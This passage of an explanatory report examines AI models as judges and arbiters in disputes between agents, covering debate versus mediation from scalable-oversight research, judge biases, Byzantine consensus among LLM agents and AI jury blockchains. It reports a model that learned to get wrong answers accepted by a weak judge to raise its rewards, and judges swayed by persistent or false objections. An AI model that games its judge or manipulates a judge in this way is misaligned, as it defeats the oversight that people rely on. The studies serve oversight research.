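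Whoever can edit the ranks has much of an arbitrator's power. AWS advises keeping the rules in a separate store so that staff can change them without reinstalling the arbiter. This makes a bad rule easy to correct, but it also lets one department quietly move its own agent up the list. Similarly, an agent that could edit the file that assigns code to teams could choose its own reviewer. Janz and colleagues require proper authorisation and an auditable record for every such decision. The record should also include the version of the rules in force, or nobody can tell later whether the arbiter applied them correctly.

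Swapping the suppliers' agents also tests whether a ranking favours a company rather than a need. A ranking that puts emergency calls above video gives the same result whichever supplier's agent handles the calls, while one that puts one supplier's agents above another's gives a different result after the swap.

Within one organisation, an agent's owner can complain about the agent's rank to a common manager. Two mobile operators that share a mast have no such manager, and each can put its own traffic first on its own list. They could agree on a common list or name an arbitrator in their contract, but they would first have to negotiate the ranks or the choice of arbitrator. An operator with other masts nearby can do without a deal, so the common ranking may well favour it.

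## A judge hears two disagreeing models: debate compared with mediation

The two operators could also name an AI model as their arbitrator. Most evidence on how well such judge agents decide comes from research on scalable oversight, the study of how people or weaker models can supervise AI systems that know more than they do. In a typical experiment, two capable models disagree about a question and a weaker model picks the answer. A platform that used a cheap model to settle disputes between expensive agents would be in much the same position.

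### What a judge agent sees and returns

A judge agent can be an ordinary language model with a prompt that sets out the case. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) give their judge a multiple-choice question, its possible answers, and each model's latest answer with its reasoning in a few steps. They randomize which model comes first and tell the judge whether the two models agree.

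The judge is also prompted to look for logical gaps and inconsistencies rather than rely on its own knowledge of the subject, and to prefer a derivation to an unsupported assertion. It returns a short reason, a winner (either model, both or neither) and one of the listed answers.

In the translation dispute, the judge would need the order, the glossary, the translated file and a statement from each agent. It might then be told to decide whether the order, read as a whole, makes the glossary compulsory. If it were told instead to decide which agent had argued better, it would award the €1,000 based on skill in arguing rather than on what the order requires.

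### Questions with and without an answer key

A program can check whether the file follows the glossary, and may do so more reliably than a judge agent. *OpenComputer* (2026) compared the two methods on 120 computer tasks that agents had attempted. A program that inspected the final state of the software matched human verdicts on 113 tasks, while a judge agent that could call up screenshots of the agents' work matched them on 95.

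The question of who should pay €100 for corrections has no agreed correct answer, so nobody can score a judge's accuracy on it. Researchers can still test whether the verdict depends on things that should not matter. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026) used 15 appeal cases from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland on which the human judges had split. Models of differing skill wrote arguments for each side, and the experiment measured how much a judge model's decision changed with the quality of the advocates. A judge has to be open to persuasion to really hear the parties, but if it always follows the more convincing advocate, it is deciding on skill.

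The accuracy figures below all come from questions with known answers. They are weak evidence of how well a judge would divide a cost.

### The objection to debate

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate as a method of AI oversight in 2018. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a human judge picks the winner. The proposal assumes that lying is harder than refuting a lie, which should favour the honest side. The three researchers left open whether people would judge such debates well enough.

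Jiang and colleagues object that a debater wins by persuading the judge, and the most persuasive argument is not always the true one. In standard debate, a debater also has to keep defending its side after its opponent has shown that side to be wrong.

One example is a puzzle that asks for 24 from the numbers 3, 3, 7 and 7, using each exactly once. Two models debated which intermediate result is correct. Claude Sonnet 4 argued for 3/7, because (3 + 3/7) × 7 = 24. GPT-4o defended 6 for five rounds without producing a calculation that worked, and objected that fractions made things complicated. The judge, GPT-4o-mini, chose 3/7, although it had picked 6 when working alone. It could check the arithmetic, but in a harder subject it might have had only the debaters' confidence to judge by.

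### The mediation procedure

The alternative borrows from human mediation, in which the parties look for the point on which their disagreement turns.

1. Both models answer the question independently and explain their reasoning.
2. If the answers differ, each model reads the other's answer and reasoning.
3. Each lists every conflict it finds, such as a different number or an unstated assumption, and records which side has the stronger argument on it.
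4. Each keeps its answer or adopts the other's, restates its reasoning and reports low, medium or high confidence.
5. The exchange continues until the models agree or have had five turns.
6. The judge reads the final positions. It can accept a shared answer, choose between two different ones or reject both.

The list of conflicts should expose the crux, which is the disputed premise or step that decides the question. In the puzzle, the crux is whether GPT-4o's calculation uses all four numbers.

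Jiang and colleagues call the procedure disagreement resolution. Its instructions serve in place of a separate mediator. In this report's terms, the models hold a structured negotiation about facts, and a judge agent then reviews the result.

### Mediation against debate

The team used three sets of expert-level multiple-choice questions: GPQA (biology, physics and chemistry), SuperGPQA (285 graduate disciplines) and Humanity's Last Exam (very hard questions from more than 100 subjects). They paired GPT-4o with Claude Sonnet 4, and GLM-4.6 with Kimi K2 Thinking, and kept 620 cases in which the two models disagreed and one was right. The judges were two much weaker models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma 3 4B.

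For comparison, the judges also answered both alone and after reading arguments from two models that had not seen each other's work. The table shows how often each method led to the right answer.

| Method | GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 | GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.2% | 19.9% | 19.6% |
| Debate | 52.2% | 46.3% | 49.2% |
| Separate arguments | 59.3% | 54.6% | 57.0% |
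| Mediation | 56.5% | 67.6% | 62.1% |
| Stronger model's first answer, no judge | 64.4% | 64.9% | 64.6% |

Mediation beat debate in 10 of the 12 combinations of questions, models and judge, and in 11 of 12 when the cases were rebalanced so that each model was right about half the time. After debates, these judges did no better on average than the 50% expected from choosing between the two answers at random.

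Always following the stronger model would have done slightly better than mediation. A company checking its own models could follow that rule, but in disputes between two parties, the one with the better model would always win.

Mediation also did worse than separate arguments for GPT-4o and Claude. On Humanity's Last Exam, Claude's first answer was right in 63.6% of cases, but after mediation the judges were right in only about 38%. Claude must have given up a correct answer in roughly a quarter of cases.

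When the two models agreed, the judge, GPT-4o-mini, accepted their answer in 605 of 607 cases. In more than a third of all cases, the models agreed on a wrong answer and the judge accepted it. Jiang and colleagues call this an agreement trap.

The models' reported confidence also did little to show when they were wrong. Jiang and colleagues scored it by the squared distance between the stated probability and the outcome, counting high confidence as 0.75. A model that always reported high confidence would score about 0.06 when right and 0.56 when wrong. GLM-4.6 scored about 0.07 and 0.54, so it was nearly as confident in its wrong answers as in its right ones. The team attributes the good results to well-calibrated models, but these scores do little to support that.

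Mediation's advantage also depended on a weak judge. For GPT-4o and Claude, mediation led debate by 6.3 percentage points with the weakest judges, but debate led by about 3 points with stronger ones. Two companies that can afford a strong judge therefore have less reason to avoid debate.

A more basic limit is that these models had nothing at stake, and Jiang and colleagues assume they are broadly honest. If the seller's agent accepts that the glossary was compulsory, its principal may lose €1,000. An agent trying to win can refuse to concede whatever the evidence, and one that concedes easily may exceed its mandate. The question of who should pay for the corrections has no correct answer for the agents to find together, so adopting the other side's view means giving in. The procedure seems best suited to narrow factual points, such as whether the glossary was attached to the order, and only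 if both principals have authorised their agents to concede them.

### The case for debate

Jiang and colleagues compared the methods only on models that were already trained, using prompts that assigned each debater a side. They did not test training models on the judge's verdicts, where rewarding persuasion should do the most harm.

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested this at Google DeepMind in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on mathematics problems and rewarded it whenever a weaker model, acting as judge, accepted its answer. The model learned to get wrong answers accepted, so its rewards rose while its accuracy fell. In the debate version, the same model also played a critic that was rewarded when the judge rejected the answer. The judge then stayed reliable for much longer, and accuracy held instead of collapsing.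 Peak accuracy rose only from 72.6% to 74.7%. Training the model on the true answers gave 77.3%.

This weakens the objection to debate, since an opponent with the opposite reward can counteract persuasion. The effect may be smaller outside mathematics. Kenton and colleagues expect that distinguishing plausible arguments from sound ones will be much harder for an AI judge where no objective answer exists.

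Debate can help even when the debaters aren't assigned sides. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), one model solved a coding or logic task and a critic could agree or disagree with the solution. In three of five pairings of debaters and judge, the judge's score for telling right solutions from wrong ones rose by 7 to 16 points compared with hearing the solver alone. The other two showed no clear effect. Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at spotting errors and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of summarising them, but five pairings are too few to establish this as a rule. Further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference, so a platform could save money by allowing each side one reply.

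Debate has also helped human judges. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, recruited 507 people for five experiments on unfamiliar scientific and technical topics. Reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, but questioning a single AI expert that argued for one answer did not improve it. Among AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that fall could be due to chance.

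The two methods can also be combined. The buyer's and seller's agents could first list where their accounts differ, then each submit one argument on the point that matters most to the dispute. This would keep the most useful part of mediation without requiring either agent to concede, but none of these experiments tested it.

### What sways an AI judge

A judge's verdict can depend more on the order in which it reads two answers than on their content. In *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026), four families of older open models compared pairs of answers in both orders, making 9,312 judgments in total. Swapping the order changed the winner in 55.4% of pairs, and in 78.8% when Gemma 2 was the judge. A judge choosing at random each time would change its verdict in half the pairs, so a higher rate means that the order drove many decisions.

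Newer models vary widely in how much the order of the answers affects their verdicts. In *BayesJudge* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 gave 908 verdicts that depended on the order, and in 794 of them it chose whichever answer came second. DeepSeek V4 Flash gave only 142 order-dependent verdicts. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), GPT-5.4 was the only one of eight judges without a clear order preference in either of two test conditions.

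The direction of the order preference can also change. GPT-4o-mini mostly favoured the second answer in *BayesJudge*, but in *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) it favoured the first in 21 of 29 questions. A correction based on one type of case could therefore make the bias worse in another. In a dispute, the party that brings the complaint normally speaks first, so an order preference would consistently favour either complainants or respondents.

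In early runs by Kenton and colleagues, critics without a word limit wrote longer and longer attacks and won almost every case. A 150-word limit prevented this but left critics less room to explain subtle errors.

Persistent objections may be the most serious problem for a live hearing. *Jagged Judges* (2026), a study from Meta, tested nine advanced models on tasks such as deciding whether a text was toxic. Trivial changes to the prompt, such as adding a random string, altered 2% to 9% of verdicts. Scripted objections repeated over ten turns altered 25% to 71%, and a second model that adapted its arguments to the judge's replies altered 62% to 91%. Where the right answer was known, most changes were for the worse. The most effective opening move was a false claim that three independent reviewers disagreed.

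These rates are probably higher than in ordinary use, because the researchers chose items on which judges were likely to be unsure, and nobody argued for the other side. Still, an agent that can keep writing to the judge after the other has finished has an advantage, so both should have the same number of submissions and the same deadline.

Hearing both sides may not be enough if only one of them argues well. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes earlier experiments in which a judge heard a single adviser. The stronger the adviser, the more often the judge agreed with it and the less accurate the judge became. A judge that hears a strong agent and a weak one could be in nearly the same position as a judge that hears only the strong one.

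Parties may also try to manipulate a judge deliberately, so the judge should treat everything they submit as evidence and never as instructions.

### When a party's agent shares the judge's model

Many AI judges favour text from their own model or from related ones. This is hard to measure, since a judge may prefer its own family's answers because they are better. Awuni and colleagues therefore kept the answers the same and changed the judge. Answers from Qwen models received 62.0% support from the Qwen judge and 54.4% from the other judges, a difference of 7.6 percentage points. All four model families showed a preference of between 3.4 and 8.4 points, with an average of 6.7. Allowing for human ratings of the answers did not reduce this preference.

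Familiarity may explain much of this preference. The judges could predict text from their own family more easily, and controlling for this reduced the measured effect by 61%, although that does not prove familiarity is the cause. Judges' preferences for their own answers vary even more. In *UDA* (2025), judges rated their own answers from 38% lower to 90% higher than other judges did.

Suppose the seller's agent runs on the same model as the judge in 100 evenly balanced disputes over €1,000 each. If the average effect carried over, about seven more verdicts would go to the seller, and buyers would lose about €7,000 more. The experiments compared answers to general prompts, so the effect in real disputes could be larger or smaller.

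This bias matters even at seven cases in 100 because it always favours the same side, whereas a judge's ordinary mistakes can hurt either. The buyer can't remove it by producing better evidence, and probably can't see it in any single verdict. It also gives companies a reason to buy their agents from whoever makes the judge. A judge with this bias would fail the test of swapping the two agents.

The most direct remedy is to use a judge from a company that supplied neither agent. If that is impossible, both parties could use the judge's model, so that sharing a model with the judge favors neither.

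### Swapping the order and hiding names

A platform can run each case twice, with the parties in opposite orders, and accept only a verdict that stays the same. This stops a judge from deciding by position alone, but Awuni and colleagues point out that it also discards any real preference the judge had when the verdict changes. With a judge as unstable as theirs, more than half of all disputes would have no winner.

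When the judge gives scores, several runs may be better than two. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) varied the order of the scoring options and averaged the results. Averaging over about three random orders gave most of the available improvement in agreement with human ratings.

Statistics can separate some of the biases. *OSCAR* (2026) estimates the effects of order, length and model family together. In its worked example, ignoring an order effect makes a judge look about half as sensitive to quality as it is. The method needs many verdicts, so it is more useful for auditing a judge than for deciding whether one translation company gets paid.

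Hiding the names of the agents' makers is easy but unreliable. *UDA* reports that large models tend to favour their own answers when the names are hidden, and do so less when the names are visible. Smaller models do the reverse. Even without names, a judge may respond to familiar wording.

*Beyond the Surface* (2025) identifies writing style as one factor that can help reduce self-preference. A platform could have an unrelated model rewrite both submissions in the same plain style. Each party would then have to approve its rewritten text, because a small change to the phrase "optional attachment" could decide the case.

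### Reasons, evidence and referral to a person

A reasoned verdict gives the losing party something to challenge, but the stated reasons may not be what caused the decision. *Jagged Judges* cites research in which models' explanations failed to mention what had influenced them. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* also reports that increasing the reasoning effort of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss did not consistently reduce order effects or improve agreement with people.

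Elasky's results suggest a more specific request, that the judge check each claim it relies on. Researchers call systems built to do this Agent-as-a-Judge. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) defines such a judge as one that carries out explicit checks and uses the results to reach its verdict. It might open files, search documents, run a program or ask another model to examine one point. In the translation dispute, it could retrieve the signed order, see whether the glossary was attached, and count how many of its terms appear in the translation.

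A judge with access to the evidence can still misread it. The judge in *OpenComputer* could retrieve more screenshots but still disagreed with people on 25 of 120 tasks. *Time to REFLECT* (2026) tested judges on the work of research agents, and the best scores were 45.7% for assessing reasoning, 54.5% for tool use and 47.5% for the final report. A judge agent deciding whether disputed research meets its contract therefore needs close supervision.

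A judge should also be able to decline to decide. The judge in *Online Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) can return "insufficient evidence" as well as a pass or a fail. Recognising an unreliable verdict is harder, because models tend to overstate their confidence. *Jagged Judges* found that the best inexpensive warning sign was disagreement among several models before anyone put pressure on them. A platform could send a person those cases and any in which the verdict changes when the parties swap places.

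People make mistakes too. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2024), an earlier paper with the same main title, found that pairs of human evaluators disagreed on about 10% to 30% of their judgments of AI agents' work. Referring a dispute to a person is therefore most useful when someone has to answer for the decision or be able to reverse it. The reviewer should get both sides' arguments and the underlying documents. A reviewer who saw only the judge's summary would be in much the same position as the participants in Carro's experiments who heard a single expert and became no more accurate.

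## Groups of agents that must agree without an arbiter

Some groups of agents must reach one decision without an outside judge. Suppose twelve companies, including the publisher and the translation company, each run an agent that keeps a copy of a shared delivery record. For every order, all twelve copies must show the same entry, either "delivered" or "not delivered". No agent outranks the others, and a few may be faulty or dishonest.

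### Why three agents can't cope with one liar

Computer scientists solved the basic version of this problem more than 40 years ago. *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) describes generals who surround a city and communicate only by messenger. When one general sends an order to the others, the procedure must ensure that all loyal recipients follow the same order and that, if the sender is loyal, they follow the order he sent.

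Now suppose that agent A reports the state of a delivery to agents B and C, which then compare what they heard. A tells B "delivered", but C tells B that A said "not delivered". Two different histories would look exactly like this to B:

- A is honest and told both agents "delivered", and C is lying about it.
- A is the liar and told B "delivered" and C "not delivered", and C is passing on the truth.

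In the first history, B must enter "delivered", because an honest sender reported it. B can't tell the two histories apart, so it must enter "delivered" in the second one too. By the same reasoning, C must always enter what A told it directly, which in the second history is "not delivered". B and C, both honest, therefore keep contradictory records.

A fourth agent, D, solves the problem. B, C and D tell each other what A told them, and each takes the majority of the three reports. If A is honest and D lies, B and C still have two correct reports out of three. If A lies, the other three are honest, so they all have the same three reports and reach the same majority.

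A group needs at least 3*f* + 1 members to tolerate *f* Byzantine ones. The proof reduces larger groups to the case of three. If six agents could tolerate two liars, then three agents could tolerate one by each simulating two of the six, which is impossible. A group of twelve can tolerate at most three liars and would need a thirteenth member to tolerate four.

Digital signatures reduce the number of members needed, because C cannot claim that A said "not delivered" without producing a message that A signed. *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults* (Pease, Shostak and Lamport, 1980) showed that 2*f* + 1 members are then enough to tolerate *f* liars, so seven are enough for three liars.

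### Agreement without truth or fairness

These results guarantee that honest agents end up with the same entry, though that entry may be wrong. If A is honest but misreads the file, every honest agent copies the mistake.

Lamport and colleagues also wanted to prevent a few traitors from leading the loyal generals into a bad plan, but they did not try to define one. They suggested a majority vote, which traitors could change only when the loyal generals were almost evenly split. Lamport and colleagues argued that neither decision could be called bad in that case. This argument is less convincing when one of the two entries costs a company €1,000.

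The bound can also be exceeded if one party registers agents under several names. If the translation company could register five of the twelve agents this way, it would control more than a third of the group. Similarly, twelve agents that run on the same model may all misread the same clause, and a protocol built to tolerate three independent faults would not protect against that.

### Language models in a number game

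The classical proofs assume that honest members carry out the procedure exactly. An agent built on a language model receives its procedure as text and may apply it differently each time. *Can AI Agents Agree?* (Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer, ETH Zurich, 2026) tested whether such agents can agree on a number when none of them prefers a particular number.

Each honest agent starts with a random whole number from 0 to 50. In every round it proposes a number, gives a short public reason, reads the other proposals and votes to stop or continue. The game ends when two-thirds of all agents vote to stop. If that hasn't happened after 50 rounds, the game ends without a result. Consensus is valid if all honest agents hold the same number and at least one of them started with it.

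The team used two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B, in groups of 4, 8 and 16 agents. It reports 600 games with no dishonest members, although the stated 25 games for each of the 12 combinations would make only 300.

| Games without dishonest agents | Valid consensus |
|---|---|
| All games | 41.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 15.8% |
| Qwen3-14B | 67.4% |
| Groups of 4 | 46.6% |
| Groups of 16 | 33.3% |
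| Qwen3-14B, told that all agents are honest | 75.4% |
| Qwen3-14B, warned that some may be dishonest | 59.1% |

Most of the failed games ran out of time, and few ended on an invalid number. Warning about malicious agents lowered the larger model's success rate by 16 percentage points, even though none were present. An operator that adds a general warning of this kind to every prompt may therefore make agreement harder.

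Ordinary software would have won every one of these games. When no agent lies, a program can have every agent adopt the lowest opening number, and the group agrees after one exchange. The models had no rule for choosing among equally good numbers, so each had to predict which number the others would pick next.

Berdoz and colleagues then added one to four dishonest agents to eight honest ones running Qwen3-14B. They report that a single dishonest agent made the success rate collapse, again mainly through timeouts. This is partly because the dishonest agents' instructions counted a timeout as a win, and because when four dishonest agents refused to stop, the game could end only if all eight honest agents voted to stop. In another respect the test was easy, because a dishonest agent had to send everyone the same message and so could not do what A does in the second history above.

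A stalled record is usually safer than a false one, but the delay can still favour one side. Until the twelve agents agree on the delivery, the publisher has its translation but the €1,000 stays in escrow.

### Removing the extreme values

*Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* (Anand and Pappas, 2026) compared a similar game directly with the classical theory. It used 15 honest agents running Llama 3.2 3B, an even smaller model, and added a growing number of dishonest ones. Under that theory, the honest agents should be able to agree despite up to seven dishonest ones, since the total of 22 is 3 × 7 + 1.

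The agents often failed well below that limit. In batches of ten games with two dishonest agents, the success rate varied from 0% to 80%, depending on the number of rounds and on a setting that controls how random the model's answers are. With six dishonest agents, no group succeeded in 10, 20 or 30 rounds. The theory proves only that a working procedure exists, so it is consistent with failures by agents that improvise their own.

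The repair was a classical filter. If a group expects up to *f* dishonest members, software removes the *f* lowest and *f* highest proposals before each agent sees them. Suppose the proposals are 1, 20, 21, 22, 22, 23 and 49, and *f* is 1. The filter removes 1 and 49, so the agent sees only proposals from 20 to 23. With the filter, nearly all groups agreed. In one small batch with no dishonest members, it raised the success rate from 60% to 100%.

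The filter kept working beyond the classical limit, but only because the opponents were crude. They were told to push towards 0 or 50 and did not know about the filter. Anand and Pappas point out that a cleverer opponent could get past it by proposing numbers inside the honest range. The filter also added little in a second network, where each agent heard only from its neighbours, because the groups already agreed without it in most games that the theory covers.

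Trimming requires values that can be ranked from lowest to highest, such as prices, dates and delivery times, so it can't be applied directly to two readings of a glossary clause. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (2026) adapts trimming to written answers by giving each one a confidence score. The agent that receives an answer computes the score, because a dishonest sender could claim to be certain.

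### Whether stronger models do better

The models in both number games are far weaker than those that companies now deploy. *Drivers of LLM Consensus Formation Under Competing Incentives* (2026) tested seven models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, in several network shapes. The open models reached consensus only if every agent could message the whole group or if a majority already agreed at the start. GPT-5.6 Sol also reached consensus when agents could message only their neighbours, because its messages included more information about other agents. When agents could not send messages, it reached consensus by readily following the majority, but it never did so in a network of tight clusters with few links between them.

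A model's general strength is a poor guide to how it will coordinate. *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (2026) recorded how often agents coordinated through a shared store of notes without being told to. GPT-6 Astra did so in all 50 runs, the small Claude Haiku 4.5 in all 40, Claude Sonnet 5 in 2 of 50, and Gemini 3.1 Pro in none of 50. The two Claude models ran on different effort settings, and using a shared store is a different skill from settling on a number. Still, twelve companies that bring twelve different agents can't assume that the stronger models will keep the group coordinated, and would have to test the actual mixture.

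### When a majority is stable enough to act on

When agents reason about a question over several rounds, the majority answer can change from one round to the next. *Reaching Agreement Among Reasoning LLM Agents* (Ruan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which three agents answer a mathematics problem with 17, 17 and 13. After reading each other's reasoning, they answer 13, 17 and 13. Software that acted on the first majority would have returned 17, which is wrong.

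The Aegean protocol accepts an answer once a minimum number of agents have supported it for a set number of consecutive rounds. If the majority answer changes from 17 to 13, for example, the count of rounds starts again. One agent acts as leader, collecting the answers and sending them back to the group. If the leader fails, the other agents elect a new one.

When three models worked on school mathematics problems and at least two had to give the same answer, accepting the first agreement gave 85% accuracy. Waiting for a second round raised this to about 98%. Third and fourth rounds did not improve accuracy, and the average time per problem rose from 4.8 seconds with one round to 9.7 with four. On olympiad problems with five models, accuracy levelled off at about 43% once three models had to agree, and requiring four or five only made the group slower.

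Aegean also saves time by cancelling agents that are still working once enough others agree. This is sensible when one company owns all the agents. If they represent different companies, the fastest agents would decide the outcome and a slower agent's answer might never be considered, which would be procedurally unfair.

The protocol's guarantees assume that agents may crash but never lie, and that an agent that reads other agents' reasoning never does worse than the best answer it has read. A dispute could easily break these assumptions. Ruan and colleagues checked the second by letting DeepSeek-R1 exchange answers with the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B. On a general knowledge test, Llama improved from 43% to 79%, while DeepSeek-R1 stayed almost level at 62% and 63%. This is good evidence that a weak model can learn from a strong one, but in larger experiments agents often abandoned correct answers.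 A mistake shared by most of the group can also last two rounds as easily as a correct answer.

### What discussion adds to a vote

If the aim is a correct answer, a group could vote without discussion. *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) separated the effect of discussion from that of voting. Five copies of a model answered questions from seven test sets, covering subjects such as arithmetic, medicine and common sense. They then either voted immediately or discussed their answers for several rounds before voting. The table shows average accuracy.

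| Method | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Two rounds of discussion, then a vote | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| Five rounds of discussion, then a vote | 70.5% | 67.6% |
| Vote without discussion | 76.9% | 72.4% |

The immediate vote scored higher than two rounds of discussion for both models, although Qwen's lead came entirely from the arithmetic test. Without that test, both methods scored about 73% for Qwen. The results were also nearly equal for a larger Qwen model with 32 billion parameters, which scored 94.3% with the vote and 94.0% with discussion on school mathematics.

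A simple model explains why talking may add so little. Suppose an agent's belief consists of five points, three for the right answer and two for a wrong one, so it gives the right answer 60% of the time. In each round it sees the answers of five agents with the same belief, itself included, and adds a point to an answer each time an agent gives it. On average three of the five are right, so the score becomes six to four, which is still 60%. Chance can raise or lower the figure in any round, but the expected value doesn't change. Mathematicians call such a process a martingale.

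Voting on independent answers changes the odds of a correct result. With two possible answers, five agents that are each right 60% of the time produce a correct majority 68% of the time, and 25 such agents do so 85% of the time. If each agent is right 40% of the time, a majority of five is right 32% of the time. Discussion may weaken the benefit of voting, because agents that have read the same answers tend to make the same mistakes.

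This model counts answers but doesn't account for the reasons behind them. When Choi and colleagues used the answer key to stop agents from abandoning correct answers, Qwen's accuracy rose to 82.9% after five rounds. Discussion evidently produces correct answers that agents then abandon. Without the key, the researchers told agents to keep any answer that matched the majority, which recovered most of the lost accuracy but still left the group slightly below a plain vote.

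The rule for ending a discussion also matters. In *Voting or Consensus?*, Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues (2025) compared four voting rules with three consensus rules, which required agreement from more than half the agents, more than two-thirds, or all of them. Each group had three agents running Llama 3 8B. On three reasoning tests, voting scored 13.2 percentage points higher on average. Nearly all of that gap came from two of the tests. On a set of murder mysteries, voting reached 54.8% and consensus 28.4%, about what one agent managed alone. On three knowledge tests, consensus was ahead by 2.8 points, but with only three runs per test this could partly be chance.

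Consensus groups finished after 1.4 rounds on average, which suggests that the agents agreed too readily. Approval voting, which lets each agent support any number of answers, had the same problem. Agents often approved every answer, and 59% of those discussions ended without a decision. Stricter consensus helped with questions that had no answer in the text, perhaps because one doubtful agent could block an invented answer. That would favour a high agreement threshold for the delivery record wherever a false entry does more harm than a delay.

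### How a correct minority loses

Following the majority helped GPT-5.6 Sol reach agreement, but it can also lead a group to reject a correct answer. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) reports on 7,300 group discussions between open models of 3 to 120 billion parameters. It compares the majority's first answer with the group's final one on six sets of questions. The figures are shares of all discussions, and a discussion counted in the last column can also be counted in another.

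| Questions | Wrong majority corrected | Correct majority lost | Correct minority overruled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 56.2% | 0.4% | 1.8% |
| Finance | 12.8% | 2.0% | 16.3% |
| Ethical judgments | 3.3% | 12.3% | 28.8% |
| All six sets | 20.7% | 3.6% | 13.5% |

A correct minority changed the group's answer in only 5.8% of discussions and failed to do so more than twice as often. Wrong majorities also stayed wrong about twice as often as they switched to the right answer. These counts don't show why agents switched, and some may have been convinced by a bad argument rather than given in to the majority.

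The table also gives a reason to discuss before voting, since discussion corrected far more wrong majorities than it spoiled correct ones. Choi's team got different results, perhaps because its agents had only one another's answers to go on, while some of the groups in Pitre's experiments could look things up. On two sets of questions that require combining several facts, access to a search tool cut the failure rate from 74.6% to 36.4%. On ethical judgments, where there is little to look up, discussion did more harm than good.

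Increasing group size from three agents to seven did not significantly reduce failures, and larger groups overruled correct minorities more often. *From Process Loss to Assembly Bonus* (2026) found that larger groups had a small benefit on logic puzzles, where agents that started out wrong corrected themselves in 38.7% of cases in groups of five and 35.1% in groups of three. It concluded that the larger groups still had the same difficulty coordinating.

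Much of the damage occurred in the second round, when agents first saw each other's answers. Premature agreement appeared in 71% of failed discussions but 20% of successful ones. Agents also grew more confident even when they were wrong. Language models classified most of the errors, though their labels matched human ones fairly well.

Suppose that nine agents read only the order and enter "delivered" in the delivery record, while a tenth opens the annex and finds that the glossary was compulsory. A vote would discard the tenth agent's finding, but a discussion could save it if the other nine open the annex instead of counting how many agents agree.

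### What to leave to code and what to the models

In both number games, the agents only had to choose one of several equally good numbers. That takes no judgement, and a program does it instantly and identically every time. Counting votes, checking signatures, trimming extreme values, breaking ties and enforcing deadlines don't take judgement either, so a group should leave them to fixed code. Models should read an order and decide whether a file satisfies it, because that does take judgement. Code can also control when the agents see each other's answers, which helps keep their judgements independent.

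For the delivery record, the publisher's agent and the translation company's agent would present evidence but not vote, since both have money at stake. The other ten can still tolerate three liars, because 10 is 3 × 3 + 1. The procedure could then run as follows:

1. Each company gets one vote, however many agents it runs, and its agent signs every message.
2. Each voting agent reads the documents and submits an answer, with the passage it relies on, before it sees any other answer.
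3. Software publishes all the answers together, and every agent must open the passages cited against its own answer before it may change its vote.
4. An entry takes effect once seven of the ten agents have supported it in two consecutive counts.
5. If no entry has enough support by the deadline, the case goes to a person.

Even if three of the seven votes come from liars, the other four are a majority of the seven honest agents. The second count guards against a majority that disappears when agents reconsider. The cited passages give a lone agent that found the annex a better chance of persuading the others, though they may still not understand it. Researchers have tested most of these parts separately, mainly on small models, but the combination is untested.

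Like mediation between models, the procedure works better for questions of fact than for dividing a cost. The companies must agree in advance what happens to the €1,000 if the deadline passes. Returning it to the publisher or releasing it to the translation company would give whichever side receives it a reason to stall. Keeping it in escrow until a person decides reduces that incentive for both sides, though the translation company still has to wait for its money.

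## AI juries for contract disputes: GenLayer, the Internet Court and the evidence from Polymarket

The ten companies that would vote on the delivery record know one another and have agreed on a procedure, whereas GenLayer has strangers vote. It runs on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers keep jointly. A program on that ledger can hold money in escrow and pay it out when a condition is met. Ordinary blockchain programs can check whether a payment has arrived, but they can't tell whether a translation follows a glossary. On GenLayer, the program can put that question to several AI models and act on their majority vote. For the publisher and the translation company, this would be arbitration by a panel, because the program would pay out the €1,000 according to the vote.

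Nearly all descriptions of the system come from its makers, and its launch has been delayed. In 2025 TokenPost reported that GenLayer aimed to open its main network by the end of the year. In January 2026 GenLayer was still announcing Bradbury, the first of two more test networks, and it planned to start its final security audits only once the second was running.

### How five validators reach a verdict

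A validator is an operator who deposits GEN, the network's token, and runs a computer connected to an AI model of the operator's choice. GenLayer's *Optimistic Democracy*, an article by the company, and GenLayer's documentation describe the same basic sequence:

1. The contract's program submits a question, such as whether the order made the glossary compulsory, and the network draws five validators at random.
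2. One of them becomes the leader. It runs the program, puts the question to its own model and proposes a result.
3. The other four run the same task on their own models, compare their results with the leader's and submit encrypted votes.
4. The leader discloses its data, and the validators reveal their votes.
5. If a majority accepts the leader's result, it becomes the provisional verdict. Otherwise another validator takes over as leader and the process starts again. If no result wins a majority, the contract stays as it was.
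6. Anyone may appeal within a set period, the finality window. If nobody does, the verdict is permanent.

The encryption keeps validators from copying one another's votes. The rule for the delivery record, which requires agents to answer before they see any other answer, has the same purpose.

### When two answers count as the same

Two models that read the same order will word their reasons differently, so the network can't require identical text. *The Equivalence Principle*, GenLayer's guide for programmers, explains that each contract's author can define which differences matter.

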